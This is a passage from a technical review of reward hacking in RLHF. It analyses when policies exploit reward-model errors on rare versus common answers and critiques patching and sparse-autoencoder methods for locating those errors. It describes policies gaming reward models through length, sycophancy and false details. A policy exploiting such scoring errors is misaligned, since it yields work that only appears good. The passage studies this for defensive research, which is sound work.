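Liu's claim that policies exploit errors on rare inputs does not depend on circuits, and there is more to support it. An optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the reference policy's probability for each answer by exp(R/β) and rescales the results. Suppose the reference policy writes a bad answer with probability 0.001. The answer deserves a score of 0, like all the others, but the reward model gives it 6. At β = 1, the optimal policy writes it with probability

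0.001·e⁶ / (0.001·e⁶ + 0.999) = 0.403 / 1.402 ≈ 0.29

At β = 0.5, the exponent doubles to 12 and the probability rises to 0.99. A sample of 100 answers from the reference policy has a 90% chance of not containing this answer, so an audit of that size would probably miss the error, even though the optimised policy gives this answer almost every time.

Overrating a rare answer changes the policy much more than underrating it. If the reward model underrated the same answer by 6 points, its probability at β = 1 would fall from 0.001 to about 0.0000025. The policy would lose an answer it hardly ever wrote, and little else would change. Most of the errors that Christian and colleagues found on one-word answers are of this kind. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a theoretical study of imperfect rewards, accordingly identifies the main danger as a bad answer that scores higher than the best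 one. It also describes a milder danger, in which a bad answer scores below the best one but above the policy's current average. The policy can then get stuck near that answer for a while, which slows improvement but doesn't cause reward hacking.

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) extend this reasoning from one answer to all of them. They rank the possible answers to a prompt by true quality on a scale from 0 to 1, with the reference policy's answers spread evenly over the scale. The reward model's scores are also spread evenly from 0 to 1, but some answers may have the wrong score. The optimised policy's true quality is then a weighted average of the answers' true quality, in which an answer with score u has a weight proportional to e^(u/β). A smaller β means stronger optimisation, which makes the result depend more on high-scoring answers that the reference policy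 seldom writes. At β = 0.1, the tenth of answers with the highest scores carries 63% of the weight, and the bottom half carries less than 1%. At β = 0.01, the top hundredth carries 63%.

This supports a narrower version of Liu's thesis, in which errors on rare answers matter little unless the reward model scores those answers highly. The calculation makes the strong assumption that the score depends only on true quality, so it leaves out reward models that prefer the longer of two equally good answers.

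Zhang and colleagues tested a related idea with rubrics. GPT-4.1 wrote grading criteria for each prompt and refined them by comparing pairs of answers. Scores on these criteria were then the reward for training an 8-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. On medical prompts, the policy trained with the initial rubrics won 21.7% of comparisons against a stronger model. This rose to 22.4% when the rubrics were refined with one pair of good answers, 26.5% with one pair of excellent answers, and 34.4% with four varied pairs of excellent answers. Better rubrics also reduced over-optimisation in longer runs. Another judge might have found smaller gains, since GPT-4.1 both wrote the criteria and judged the comparisons, but the results suggest that accuracy on rare, excellent answers is worth improving. Zhang and colleagues warn that a reward model trained directly on answers from stronger models may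 learn their superficial features instead, and CART's synthetic examples could have the same effect.

Some of a reward model's errors are on answers too rare to exploit. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that how well a KL penalty protects against reward hacking depends on how quickly errors become less likely as they get larger. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than any exponential, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score while staying very close to the reference policy and being no more useful than it. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, answers keep getting better as the penalty is weakened.

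Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. For Starling 7B-alpha, the scores of 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. They also searched for high-scoring token sequences. The best one they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary texts, but its log-probability under the Llama model was about −1,340. The optimal policy would write this sequence half the time only if β fell below about 0.0014. These results are reassuring about gibberish but less so about answers that are merely uncommon, because a sample of 16,000 is likely to miss anything much rarer than one in 16,000. Kwa and colleagues also measured the distribution of scores, not of errors, and they doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice.

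The most exploitable answers should thus lie in between, common enough under the reference policy for optimisation to reach but too rare in the preference data for the reward model's error to have been corrected. An answer can be both, since the preference data are often written by other models. The reward model may then misjudge it from the first step of policy training, and a much smaller error is enough to make it dominant.

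### Why rare prompts stay rare

Liu writes the reward model's input as a single x, which combines the prompt and the answer, but an analysis of reward hacking has to separate the two. In single-turn training, the prompts come from a fixed set, and the policy only writes the answers. If 2% of the prompts concern an obscure area of law, that share will still be 2% after optimisation. The policy may learn bad answers to these prompts and may carry some bad habits over to others, but it can't raise its average score by increasing the share of prompts on which the reward model errs. In conversations with several turns, it has more influence over the prompts, because its earlier answers become part of the later input.

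*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) calls the two kinds of change prompt shift and response shift. Prompt shift can occur when developers train a reward model in one domain and use it in another. Response shift, the only one that optimisation directly produces, occurs when a different model writes the answers or when the policy changes during training.

It also appears to do more damage. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) tested the two separately by translating English texts and summaries into French, Spanish and German. It used a small reward model from OpenAssistant, an open project. The table gives the model's accuracy and its calibration error, which is the average gap between its confidence in a choice and how often such choices are right.

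| Prompt | Answers | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar prompts lowered accuracy by 2 points and unfamiliar answers by almost 7. LeVine and colleagues also altered random words in the texts. When they altered the answers moderately, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model was overconfident. When they altered the answers heavily, confidence fell too and the calibration error became small. This result fits Liu's expectation of overconfidence on rare inputs when answers are somewhat unusual, but not when they are very unusual. It comes from one small model, and translation may have introduced mistakes that changed which summary was better.

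One reason for the difference may be that reward models' scores depend too little on the prompt. *DARM* (2026), which proposes a new training objective, starts from the observation that reward models rely too heavily on features of the answer alone. A reward model that makes little use of the prompt will lose little accuracy when the prompt is unfamiliar. LeVine and colleagues found that even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than they had expected. A policy could exploit this insensitivity with answers that sound good whatever the question, and such answers need not be rare.

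### Reward hacking with ordinary text

Many known hacks exploit properties of ordinary answers, and length is the standard example. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that reward hacking mostly occurs in meaningful text and relies on superficial features that correlate with high scores. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly describes optimisation as a search for properties that the evaluator readily rewards and the policy can easily exaggerate.

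Optimization exaggerates common properties more easily than rare ones. If all other answers score the same, the reward model has to overrate a kind of answer with reference probability q by β·ln((1 − q)/q) before the optimal policy produces it half the time. For q = 0.001 this is 6.9β, and for q = 0.3 it is 0.85β. An error on the common kind can therefore be about eight times smaller and have the same effect. Rare answers are the greater threat only if the reward model's errors on them are large enough to make up for their rarity.

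Biases of this kind can come from plentiful data instead of missing data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces several of them to patterns in the training data of widely used reward models. Across the biases tested, the model's preference conflicted with that of the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. Movva and colleagues' experiment with LMArena votes is a clearer case, because reversing the labels on 1,000 pairs fixed much of the reward model's failure on safety prompts. The reward model had learned from those pairs, and more votes like them would probably have strengthened the bias.

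The two explanations can also apply to the same hack. A reward model may learn from ordinary answers of 200 to 400 words that longer is better. A policy trained against it might then write 2,000-word answers, which are rare in the preference data. The reward model would have learned the preference from common examples, and would still apply it at 2,000 words because it had seen so few answers that long. Adding bad 2,000-word answers to the training data might limit the hack but leave the preference among ordinary answers unchanged.

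Liu is therefore right that errors on rare inputs can cause reward hacking, provided that the reward model overrates the answers and the policy can reach them. The stronger claim, that reward hacking is fundamentally a long-tail failure, does not fit hacks that reward models learn from common data. There is also no direct evidence that reward models have specialised circuits. Researchers could test the effect of rare inputs by training several reward models on the same common pairs but different numbers of rare ones, optimising a policy against each, and measuring how much of the resulting reward hacking involves the rare kinds of answer. To test the role of circuits, they would also have to find neurons that respond more strongly to rare pairs, silence them, and see whether the policy still learns the same hacks.

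## How can one score be traced through the network?

Before researchers can silence the part of a reward model that causes an error, they have to find it. Nadaf's software library, reward-lens, has three main tools for this. One follows the provisional score from layer to layer, another splits the final score among the sublayers, and the third swaps activations between two answers to see how the score changes. Nadaf tried them on Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM, using about 695 RewardBench pairs per model. Swapping activations pointed to different sublayers than splitting the score did.

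### Following the score through the layers

Call the internal state at the last token after layer ℓ h(ℓ). The Reward Lens treats this state as if it were the final one:

r(ℓ) = w·h(ℓ) + b

For a preference pair, the library computes this provisional score for both answers and subtracts the rejected answer's score from the preferred answer's. It then finds the first layer at which this gap reaches half its final value and has the same sign as that value. Nadaf calls that layer's position, as a fraction of the network's depth, the crystallisation depth. If the final gap is 6 points and the gap first reaches 3 points at layer 29 of 32, the crystallisation depth is about 0.9. The calculation needs two passes through the network and takes about five seconds.

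The table gives the average depth for each type of pair, with the standard deviation across pairs, and the average size of the final gap. The two models score on very different scales, so their gaps are not comparable.

| Type of pair | Skywork depth | Skywork gap | ArmoRM depth | ArmoRM gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 6.4 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 9.4 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.10 |
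| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 4.5 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 5.2 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.05 |

In the Skywork model, the gap formed late for every type of pair, which Nadaf considers consistent with a single preference mechanism near the output. The gap formed earlier and less predictably in ArmoRM, which Nadaf attributes to the model's multiple objectives. The lens may also explain the ArmoRM result. It follows the mean of ArmoRM's 19 directions, whereas the real score weights them differently for each prompt, so the final gap along the mean direction may be close to zero even when the real gap is not. Small fluctuations in early layers can then easily exceed half of that final gap. The ArmoRM figures fit this explanation, since smaller average gaps go with earlier average depths.

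The lens detects only what already lies along w, so a network with a late crystallisation depth may still represent which answer is better in earlier layers. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) fitted a separate probe at each layer of a language model to predict the model's preferences. The probe at layer 2 already had a correlation of about 0.6 with those preferences, but the direction that carried the information did not settle until around layer 26. A spurious feature could likewise be present in a reward model from the first few layers and appear in the lens only near the end.

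### Splitting the score among the sublayers

Component attribution computes each term of the sum that makes up the score:

r = w·h_embed + Σ [w·attn(ℓ) + w·mlp(ℓ)] + b

Here h_embed is the initial vector at the last token, and attn(ℓ) and mlp(ℓ) are the updates that the two sublayers of layer ℓ add there. The split is exact only if it includes the normalisation step before the scoring layer. Llama models divide the final state by its root-mean-square size, N, and multiply each of its 4,096 numbers by a learned factor. These factors can be folded into w, but N depends on the text:

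r = (1/N)·{w·h_embed + Σ [w·attn(ℓ) + w·mlp(ℓ)]} + b

The two answers in a pair have different values of N, so ignoring N can distort the estimate of how much each sublayer adds to the gap. Nadaf leaves N out of the formulas and reports that this makes little difference to the crystallisation depths, but that check does not cover attribution.

The results were very uniform for the Skywork model. Its last MLP sublayer, MLP 31 (the numbering starts at 0), was among the ten largest contributors in 596 of 600 pairs on helpfulness, safety and correctness, and MLP 30 was among them in 588. In ArmoRM, MLP 31 was also the sublayer most often in the top ten, in 581 of 600 pairs, but second place went to MLP 30 for helpfulness and correctness and to MLP 12, from the middle of the network, for safety.

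By this measure, the last few MLPs produce most of the Skywork model's score. But attribution counts only what each sublayer directly adds along w, not the cause of that addition, which may be many layers earlier.

### Directions for named concepts

Neither tool shows which properties a reward model rewards, so Nadaf also looked for directions that correspond to six concepts. For each concept, the library takes pairs of texts, one with more of the concept than the other, and subtracts one text's internal state from the other's. It averages the differences and scales the result to length 1, which gives a direction v. The cosine of the angle between v and w measures how well the concept aligns with the reward. To test how v affects the score, the library adds α·v to the state at the last token, for six values of α between −2 and 2, and fits a line to the changes in the score.

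| Concept | Skywork alignment | Skywork slope | ArmoRM alignment | ArmoRM slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 0.074 | 0.0034 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | −0.052 | −0.0032 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 0.080 | 0.0079 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 0.047 | 0.0040 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 0.062 | 0.0063 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 0.080 | 0.0063 |

The Skywork model's score rose in almost perfectly straight lines, and Nadaf takes this as strong evidence that the network represents the agreement concept as a linear direction. However, the library works at the final layer by default. Apart from the normalisation, the score there is a linear function of the state, so adding α·v must change it by

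w·(h + αv) − w·h = α·(w·v) = α·|w|·cos(v, w)

Any direction, even a meaningless one, would give a straight line with a slope proportional to its alignment. The Skywork figures fit this pattern: the slope divided by the alignment is between 2.8 and 3.0 for all six concepts. Adding the direction at an earlier layer would be a real test, because later sublayers could then respond to it.

The concept names are also doubtful. The confidence and hedging directions raise the Skywork model's score by similar amounts, even though the two concepts are near opposites. The example texts may have differed in some other property, such as how well they answered the question.

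In a separate test, Nadaf compared confident and hedged versions of the same answer, using only two pairs. The Skywork model gave the *confident* version the lower score. Nadaf probes for reward hacking with one to three pairs per property and reports Cohen's d, the average change in score divided by its standard deviation. For sycophancy, also with two pairs, d was −5.82 for Skywork and −11.92 for ArmoRM. Such large values mean little in samples this small. For example, changes of −1.0 and −1.4 points give a d four times as large as changes of −1 and −5, even though the average change is less than half as large. Nadaf treats these results as rough indications and recommends at least 30 pairs per property.

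### Swapping activations between two answers

Activation patching intervenes in the computation. The library runs the reward model on both answers and stores the sublayers' outputs. It then runs the model on one answer again, replacing one sublayer's output with the stored output from the other answer, and lets all later sublayers recompute. The effect is the drop in the score:

effect = r(original run) − r(run with the replaced output)

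*Noising* replaces one sublayer's output in the run on the preferred answer with its output from the rejected answer. If the score drops, the original output was necessary for the high score. *Denoising* puts one sublayer's output from the preferred answer into the run on the rejected answer, to test whether it is sufficient to raise the score. *Zero ablation* replaces the output with zeros and needs no second answer, but Nadaf warns that it puts the network in a state it doesn't encounter on real text.

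Patching and attribution can give different results. Suppose an early attention sublayer detects a list but writes nothing along w, and a later MLP responds to its signal by adding 3 points. Attribution gives the attention sublayer 0 points and the MLP 3. Replacing either sublayer's output with its output on an answer without a list lowers the score by 3 points. But if a backup sublayer adds the 3 points whenever the MLP doesn't, replacing the MLP's output no longer changes the score, although attribution still gives the MLP 3 points.

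*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) separates a component's direct effect on the output from its indirect effect through later layers. The direct effect is the change in the output when researchers replace the component's contribution to the final sum and leave all other components as they were. The indirect effect is the rest of the total effect. Attribution concerns the direct effect and patching measures the total, so they are likely to disagree about early sublayers.

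### Two rankings of the same sublayers

Nadaf compared the methods on the first pair from each of three types, applying noising to all 64 sublayers. The table shows the three highest-ranked sublayers for the helpfulness pair in the Skywork model, with values in points.

| Rank | Attribution | Patching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MLP 31 (5.60) | MLP 0 (30.31) |
| 2 | MLP 30 (1.90) | MLP 1 (11.53) |
| 3 | MLP 29 (0.91) | Attention 0 (6.09) |

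The late MLPs that had the highest attribution had almost no effect when patched. To compare the full rankings, Nadaf calculated rank correlations, which are 1 if two rankings of the sublayers are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

| Type of pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
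| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Nadaf concludes that attribution does not predict causal importance, but the evidence for a *negative* relationship is weak. With only three pairs, a standard 95% confidence interval for the mean Skywork correlation runs from about −0.73 to 0.21. Patching all the sublayers takes about 30 minutes per pair, so covering all 695 pairs would have taken nearly 350 hours per model. A few extreme values can also change the correlation. For the ArmoRM correctness pair, it was 0.42 when Nadaf used the amounts instead of the ranks. Still, none of the six pairs showed close agreement between attribution and causal importance, which is reason enough not to treat a large contribution as a cause.

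In language models, other attribution methods have matched patching somewhat better. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) ranked the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a method that passes credit backwards through the network. The ranking had a rank correlation of 0.39 with patching. About 900 of the heads had almost no effect, so noise largely determined their order. Such noise could pull Nadaf's correlations towards zero, but it wouldn't make them negative.

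### Is redundancy the reason?

Nadaf attributes the disagreement to redundancy. If a late MLP fails, other paths through the network compensate, but nothing downstream can make up for damage to the early layers. The backup sublayer in the invented example compensates in the same way as these other paths.

This explanation does not fit MLP 31 well. MLP 31 is the last sublayer, followed only by the normalisation and the scoring layer, so nothing after it can compensate. If the 5.60 points are its share of the gap between the two answers, replacing its output at the last token should lower the score by roughly that amount, but the reported effect was near zero.

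The way the library handles answers of different lengths could account for this. It replaces activations position by position, and only up to the length of the shorter text. If the rejected answer is shorter, the last token of the preferred answer keeps its own activations. The score depends on MLP 31 only through that token, so patching MLP 31 would not change the score. Patching MLP 30 could have a small effect, because the attention sublayer in layer 31 can still pass information from earlier positions to the last token. Changes made in early layers can reach the last token through many more attention sublayers, so early sublayers would dominate the patching results even in a network without redundancy. Nadaf doesn't give the answers' lengths, so this is a conjecture, but patching MLP 31 at the last token alone would settle it.

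The large effects in early layers may also occur because patching garbles the input to later layers, which lowers the score. For example, position 40 may hold "because" in one answer and "rain" in the other. After a patch to MLP 0, the state at that position combines the token vector for "because" with an update computed for "rain". This happens wherever the answers differ, so the later layers receive a sequence of states that no real text would produce.

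The size of the effect supports this interpretation. Patching MLP 0 lowered the score by 30.31 points, while the average gap between preferred and rejected answers on helpfulness pairs was 6.4. Unless this pair had an exceptionally large gap, the patched answer scored far below the rejected one. A patch that only removed what made the preferred answer better should have lowered its score to about that of the rejected answer.

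Corruption doesn't explain everything, however. On the Skywork correctness pair, the largest effects came from attention sublayers in the middle of the network, at layers 11, 9 and 14 (15.75, 13.94 and 13.03 points). These effects also exceed the average gap of 4.5, but garbled input gives no reason to expect the largest effects in the middle layers. Redundancy can also produce excessive effects. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for a simplified network, that the effects of patching and deleting a component depend on different quantities, and that neither limits the other. Patching redundant components may show too large an effect, while deleting them may make them seem dispensable. We can't tell from Nadaf's experiment how much corruption and redundancy each contribute.

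### What patching and circuit tests can establish

Patching experiments often produce unnatural internal states. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, explain why with a geometric example. In the example, all natural states lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge. A patch that takes the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that the same problem arises for almost any shape, and they observed it in three common kinds of intervention.

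Such a divergence is harmless if it doesn't affect what later layers compute, just as a change at right angles to w doesn't affect the score. But if it activates pathways that natural inputs never use, the output may seem to confirm a hypothesis for the wrong reason.

Nadaf's library includes a check based on this work. It measures how far a patched activation lies from the average of ordinary ones, using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much activations usually vary in each direction. The library flags distances above 2 and labels a flagged patch harmful if its effect is at least a tenth of the original gap. The threshold looks far too low. If activations with 4,096 dimensions follow a normal distribution, a typical one is about √4096 = 64 units from the average, so the check would flag nearly every activation, patched or not. It would then label every patch with a substantial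 effect harmful, even if the sublayer caused the preference.

Testing a whole circuit raises similar problems. Researchers usually keep the proposed circuit, replace the signals from the rest of the network, and check whether the output stays the same. A faithful circuit should be both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour. Barez and colleagues write that small circuits seldom meet both conditions, and that circuits typically explain 60–80% of the variation in behaviour.

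Even a high score on this test may be misleading. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared circuits of equal size in language models. Across four discovery methods, the circuit that scored better on the usual measure reproduced the model's answers less well on new prompts in 13.2% to 24.4% of comparisons. The type of replacement also mattered. On a task about completing a range of years, the worse of two artificially altered circuits got the better score in 4.4% of comparisons when the replacement signals came from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were zeros.

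Geng and colleagues blame the altered surroundings, which give the circuit inputs it would not normally receive. Restoring some of the original signals reversed the wrong ranking in 96 of 100 cases, although they had selected these cases from the most persistent ones. Their measure of which circuit is better also relies on replaced signals, so it isn't entirely independent. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with reward models, but any proposed circuit for rare errors would face the same difficulty. That includes the circuits in Liu's proposal, whose final check relies on patching.

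### Finding the cause of a rare error

Nadaf did not select pairs because they were rare or because the reward model had misjudged them, so these experiments don't identify the cause of any rare error. Identifying one would require more careful comparisons. For example, to study the bias towards false details that Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found in a newer Skywork model, researchers could start with two answers of equal length that differ only in one phrase, which is a false detail in one answer and a vague statement in the other. They could then patch only from that phrase onwards, with the remaining words aligned. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) takes similar precautions with language models. It uses prompts with one fixed structure and patches individual positions only in the part where the two texts diverge.

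To avoid mixing texts, *Alignment is Localized* (2025) runs the same text through two versions of a language model, from before and after preference training, and swaps one layer's states between them. The same could be done with the two reward models that Movva, Milli and colleagues trained, one on original safety labels and one on corrected labels. If moving a layer's states from the corrected model into the faulty one restored a sensible score, that layer would be a good candidate for further study. However, the two models might encode information differently, so the swap could still produce unnatural states.

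Researchers also need to show that a component is specific to the error. MLP 0 affects almost every score because it processes every word. Barez and colleagues propose a simple measure of specificity:

specificity = |effect on the target behaviour| / (sum of |effects| on the target and control behaviours)

If a component has an effect of 30 points on the target and on each of four controls, its specificity is 30/150, or 0.2. A component with an effect of 2 points on the target and 0.1 on each control has a specificity of 2/2.4, or about 0.83, which makes it much more worth investigating even though its effect is smaller.

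*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) obtained this kind of evidence from two patching contrasts. One changed whether the user had stated a misleading opinion, and the other changed the labels of the possible answers. Some early attention heads mattered only in the opinion contrast, while later heads mattered in both. This separated heads that carry the user's opinion from heads that retrieve an answer, and intervening on a few of the early ones substantially reduced sycophantic agreement. In a reward model, one contrast could change the false detail and the other something that actually improves an answer.

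Researchers disagree about whether to trust patching or attribution to locate a mechanism. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026), which studies how language models handle contradictory examples, prefers attribution because patching the heads that detect a conflict removes the conflict, making those heads look as if they had resolved it. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) found that in networks that fit equations to data, attribution selected more components than necessary and gave no clear cut-off. For a biased score, patching could show which early sublayers pick up the false detail, and attribution could show which late sublayers turn that information into extra points.

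Whole sublayers are probably too coarse for a rare error. At Nadaf's speed of about 28 seconds per patch, however, testing all 458,752 MLP neurons separately would take about 149 days for a single pair. A faster method, attribution patching, estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

effect ≈ (gradient of r with respect to the activation) · (original activation − replacement)

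For MLP 31 at the last token, the gradient is w, apart from the normalisation, so this method and component attribution give it the same share of the gap. For earlier sublayers, the gradient includes the routes through later layers that component attribution leaves out.

The estimate is not always reliable. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested it on two models that control robots. Its rank correlation with exact patching was 0.972 in one model, but in the other it predicted the largest positive effect for a type of change whose real effect was negative. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), which proposes a correction, notes that such estimates can also fail when positive and negative terms cancel. Researchers could use the estimate to shortlist neurons and then patch those exactly.

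A single pair would still not be enough. Discovery methods usually average effects over many examples to reduce noise. An average over ordinary pairs would hide a neuron that matters only for a rare kind of answer, so the examples would all have to contain the same rare error, and few such examples may exist. Paraphrasing them could provide more, and Barez and colleagues recommend checking that a component's effect stays the same across paraphrases. If the effect disappeared when the false detail was worded differently, the component would more likely be responding to particular words than to the detail.

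## What do sparse autoencoders find in reward models?

Patching can identify a sublayer, but a sublayer handles many concepts at once, and a single neuron often does too. Sparse autoencoders break an internal state into a sum of a few features, which are easier to interpret. If the features have clear meanings, researchers can split a score into contributions from each one, such as +1.5 points for a refusal or -0.5 points for an insult.

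Sparse autoencoders have found many interpretable features in reward models, mostly related to safety, and changing one of these features can move scores in the intended direction. They are less likely to reveal the cause of a rare error, because both their training and the usual ways of choosing features favour common concepts.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder turns an internal state x into a long list z of feature activations, and the decoder turns the list back into an approximation x̂ of the state:

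z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

W_enc and W_dec are matrices, and b_pre is a constant vector. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained such an autoencoder on a small reward model, with a dictionary of 16,384 features for states of 2,048 numbers. TopK keeps the 64 largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so at most 64 features describe any one state. Training minimises the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between x and x̂ averaged over many states.

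Older autoencoders have no fixed limit and instead add an L1 penalty, the sum of the activations' sizes times a constant λ:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ·(|z₁| + … + |z_M|)

Penalizing the number of active features would be more direct, but Barez and colleagues explain that the gradient of this count is zero almost everywhere, so gradient-based training can't minimize it. Under the L1 penalty, the autoencoder could lower its loss without becoming sparser, by shrinking all activations and lengthening the decoder's columns to compensate. Researchers therefore usually fix the length of each column at 1. The penalty still makes activations too small. For a single feature with a true strength of 2.0, the loss (2.0 − z)² + λz is smallest at z = 2.0 − λ/2, so λ = 0.4 gives 1.8. The top-k design avoids this shrinkage.

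Features come without labels, so researchers collect the texts that activate each feature most strongly and ask a language model what those texts have in common. The resulting label describes the strongest activations and may fit weaker ones badly.

### Splitting a score into features

If an autoencoder reads the final state h, the equation r = w·h + b turns its features into amounts of reward. The state is a sum of features with activations f_i and directions d_i, plus a constant vector b_dec and an error e that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Multiplying each part by w gives

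r = Σ f_i(w·d_i) + w·b_dec + b + w·e

The factor w·d_i is the feature's alignment with the reward direction, which is the number of points one unit of the feature adds to the reward. As Nadaf points out, this alignment doesn't depend on the text, so researchers can rank every feature in the dictionary by it without running the reward model.

Suppose an answer activates three features with strengths 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0, and their alignments are 0.8, −1.0 and 1.5. The features contribute 1.6 − 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.6 points. If the rejected answer has the same first two activations but not the third, its features contribute 1.1 points, so the third feature accounts for the whole gap of 1.5. The constants cancel in this comparison, but the two answers' error terms generally do not.

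TopK chooses features by activation, regardless of their effect on the score. With k = 2, the autoencoder in this example would drop the second feature, and the contributions would add up to 3.1 instead of 2.6.

The error term can matter even when the reconstruction looks excellent. If w has length 1, a state of length 100 that extends 5 units along w gets 5 points of its score from that component. Losing the component completely would add 25 to the squared error, which is only 0.25% of the state's squared length of 10,000. Real autoencoders are unlikely to miss exactly this direction, but the training loss gives it no special weight. Researchers can check for this by putting the reconstructed states back into the reward model and comparing the scores with the originals. The comparison would have to report rare inputs separately to be informative about the long tail.

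Like component attribution, the decomposition counts only the direct contribution of a feature from an earlier layer. Nadaf's library includes the decomposition, but Nadaf had not yet applied it to a reward model and names this as the next priority. It is still unknown whether a few features account for most of the variation in reward. Training an autoencoder for one layer of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 8 to 24 hours on a single GPU.

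### Finding safety features by contrast

Shi and colleagues looked for features that differ between chosen and rejected answers, rather than using the reward direction to select them. They first fine-tuned Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters into reward models on about 102,000 preference pairs about safety. They then trained autoencoders on states from three quarters of the way through the networks, using 100 million tokens of web text and then the preference data. In the second stage, they used only the last token of each sentence, often a punctuation mark, because the state there tends to carry information about the whole sentence.

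For each feature, they added up the activations over all chosen answers (h⁺) and over all rejected answers (h⁻), and computed

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ across all features. If C is 100, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 gets 200/500 = 0.4. GPT-4o then read texts that activated the features with the largest positive or negative values and rated each feature's relevance to safety from 1 to 5. Shi and colleagues kept 32 features with the top rating, including ones for data privacy, refusals to help with crime, insults and hacking. On 500 randomly chosen features, GPT-4o and human annotators gave the same rating over 80% of the time and never differed by more than 2 points.

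These ratings concern a feature's topic and can leave its role unclear. The top-ranked feature had s = 0.59, so it was more active in chosen answers, but GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harm. Refusals that name the harm may also activate it. Another feature counts as unsafe because it is more active in rejected answers, although a human annotator described it as text about *avoiding* violence. In one of its printed example pairs, the rejected answer refuses to give tips for a move in a video game. The feature may therefore represent excessive caution.

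In the main experiment, Shi and colleagues tested whether the 32 features identify the pairs from which a reward model learns about safety. They gave each pair a safety score. The score is high if the chosen answer activates the safe features more, and the unsafe features less, than the rejected answer does. They then either swapped the labels of the highest-scoring pairs or removed the lowest-scoring pairs, and trained new reward models on the changed data. For comparison, they also chose pairs at random or by the gap between the original reward model's scores for the two answers. The table shows percentage accuracy on the safety and chat parts of the first RewardBench.

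| Change to the training data | Safety, 1B | Chat, 1B | Safety, 3B | Chat, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| 5% swapped, at random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| 5% swapped, by score gap | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| 5% swapped, by features | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |
| 4% removed, at random | 93.0 | 91.1 | 94.3 | 92.7 |
| 4% removed, by score gap | 92.8 | 88.8 | 94.5 | 91.9 |
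| 4% removed, by features | 94.2 | 90.8 | 96.5 | 90.9 |

Swapping the labels on the pairs that the features selected lowered safety accuracy by about 20 points and left chat accuracy intact. Selecting pairs by the gap in the reward model's scores lowered both. When GPT-4o-mini read and ranked the pairs for the smaller model, swapping 5% of the labels hardly changed safety accuracy (91.9%) but lowered chat accuracy to 76.8%. The features therefore picked out the pairs that matter specifically for safety better than the reward model's scores or GPT-4o-mini did.

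Removing pairs brought gains of under 2 points, and removing 4% worked best of the five rates tested. These gains are similar in size to the noise. When the data was changed at random, the smaller model's safety accuracy ranged from 91.2% to 93.2%. For the larger model with 8% of pairs removed, Shi and colleagues report both 95.95% and 94.83% for what appears to be the same setting. They suggest that removing more than a few per cent discards rare borderline cases that help the reward model generalise. If so, using features to clean the data could make errors on rare inputs worse.

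All these results come from newly trained reward models, so they show that the features describe the *data* well, but not whether the original reward model relies on them. Shi and colleagues tested that only briefly, by multiplying the activation of one refusal-related feature by 5 while the reward model scored 20 safety pairs and 20 chat pairs. The chosen answers gained 1.04 points on the safety pairs, which shows that the feature affects the score, and 0.02 on the chat pairs. The small change on chat pairs mainly confirms that the feature is rarely active there, because multiplying an activation of zero has no effect.

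### Building the features into the reward model

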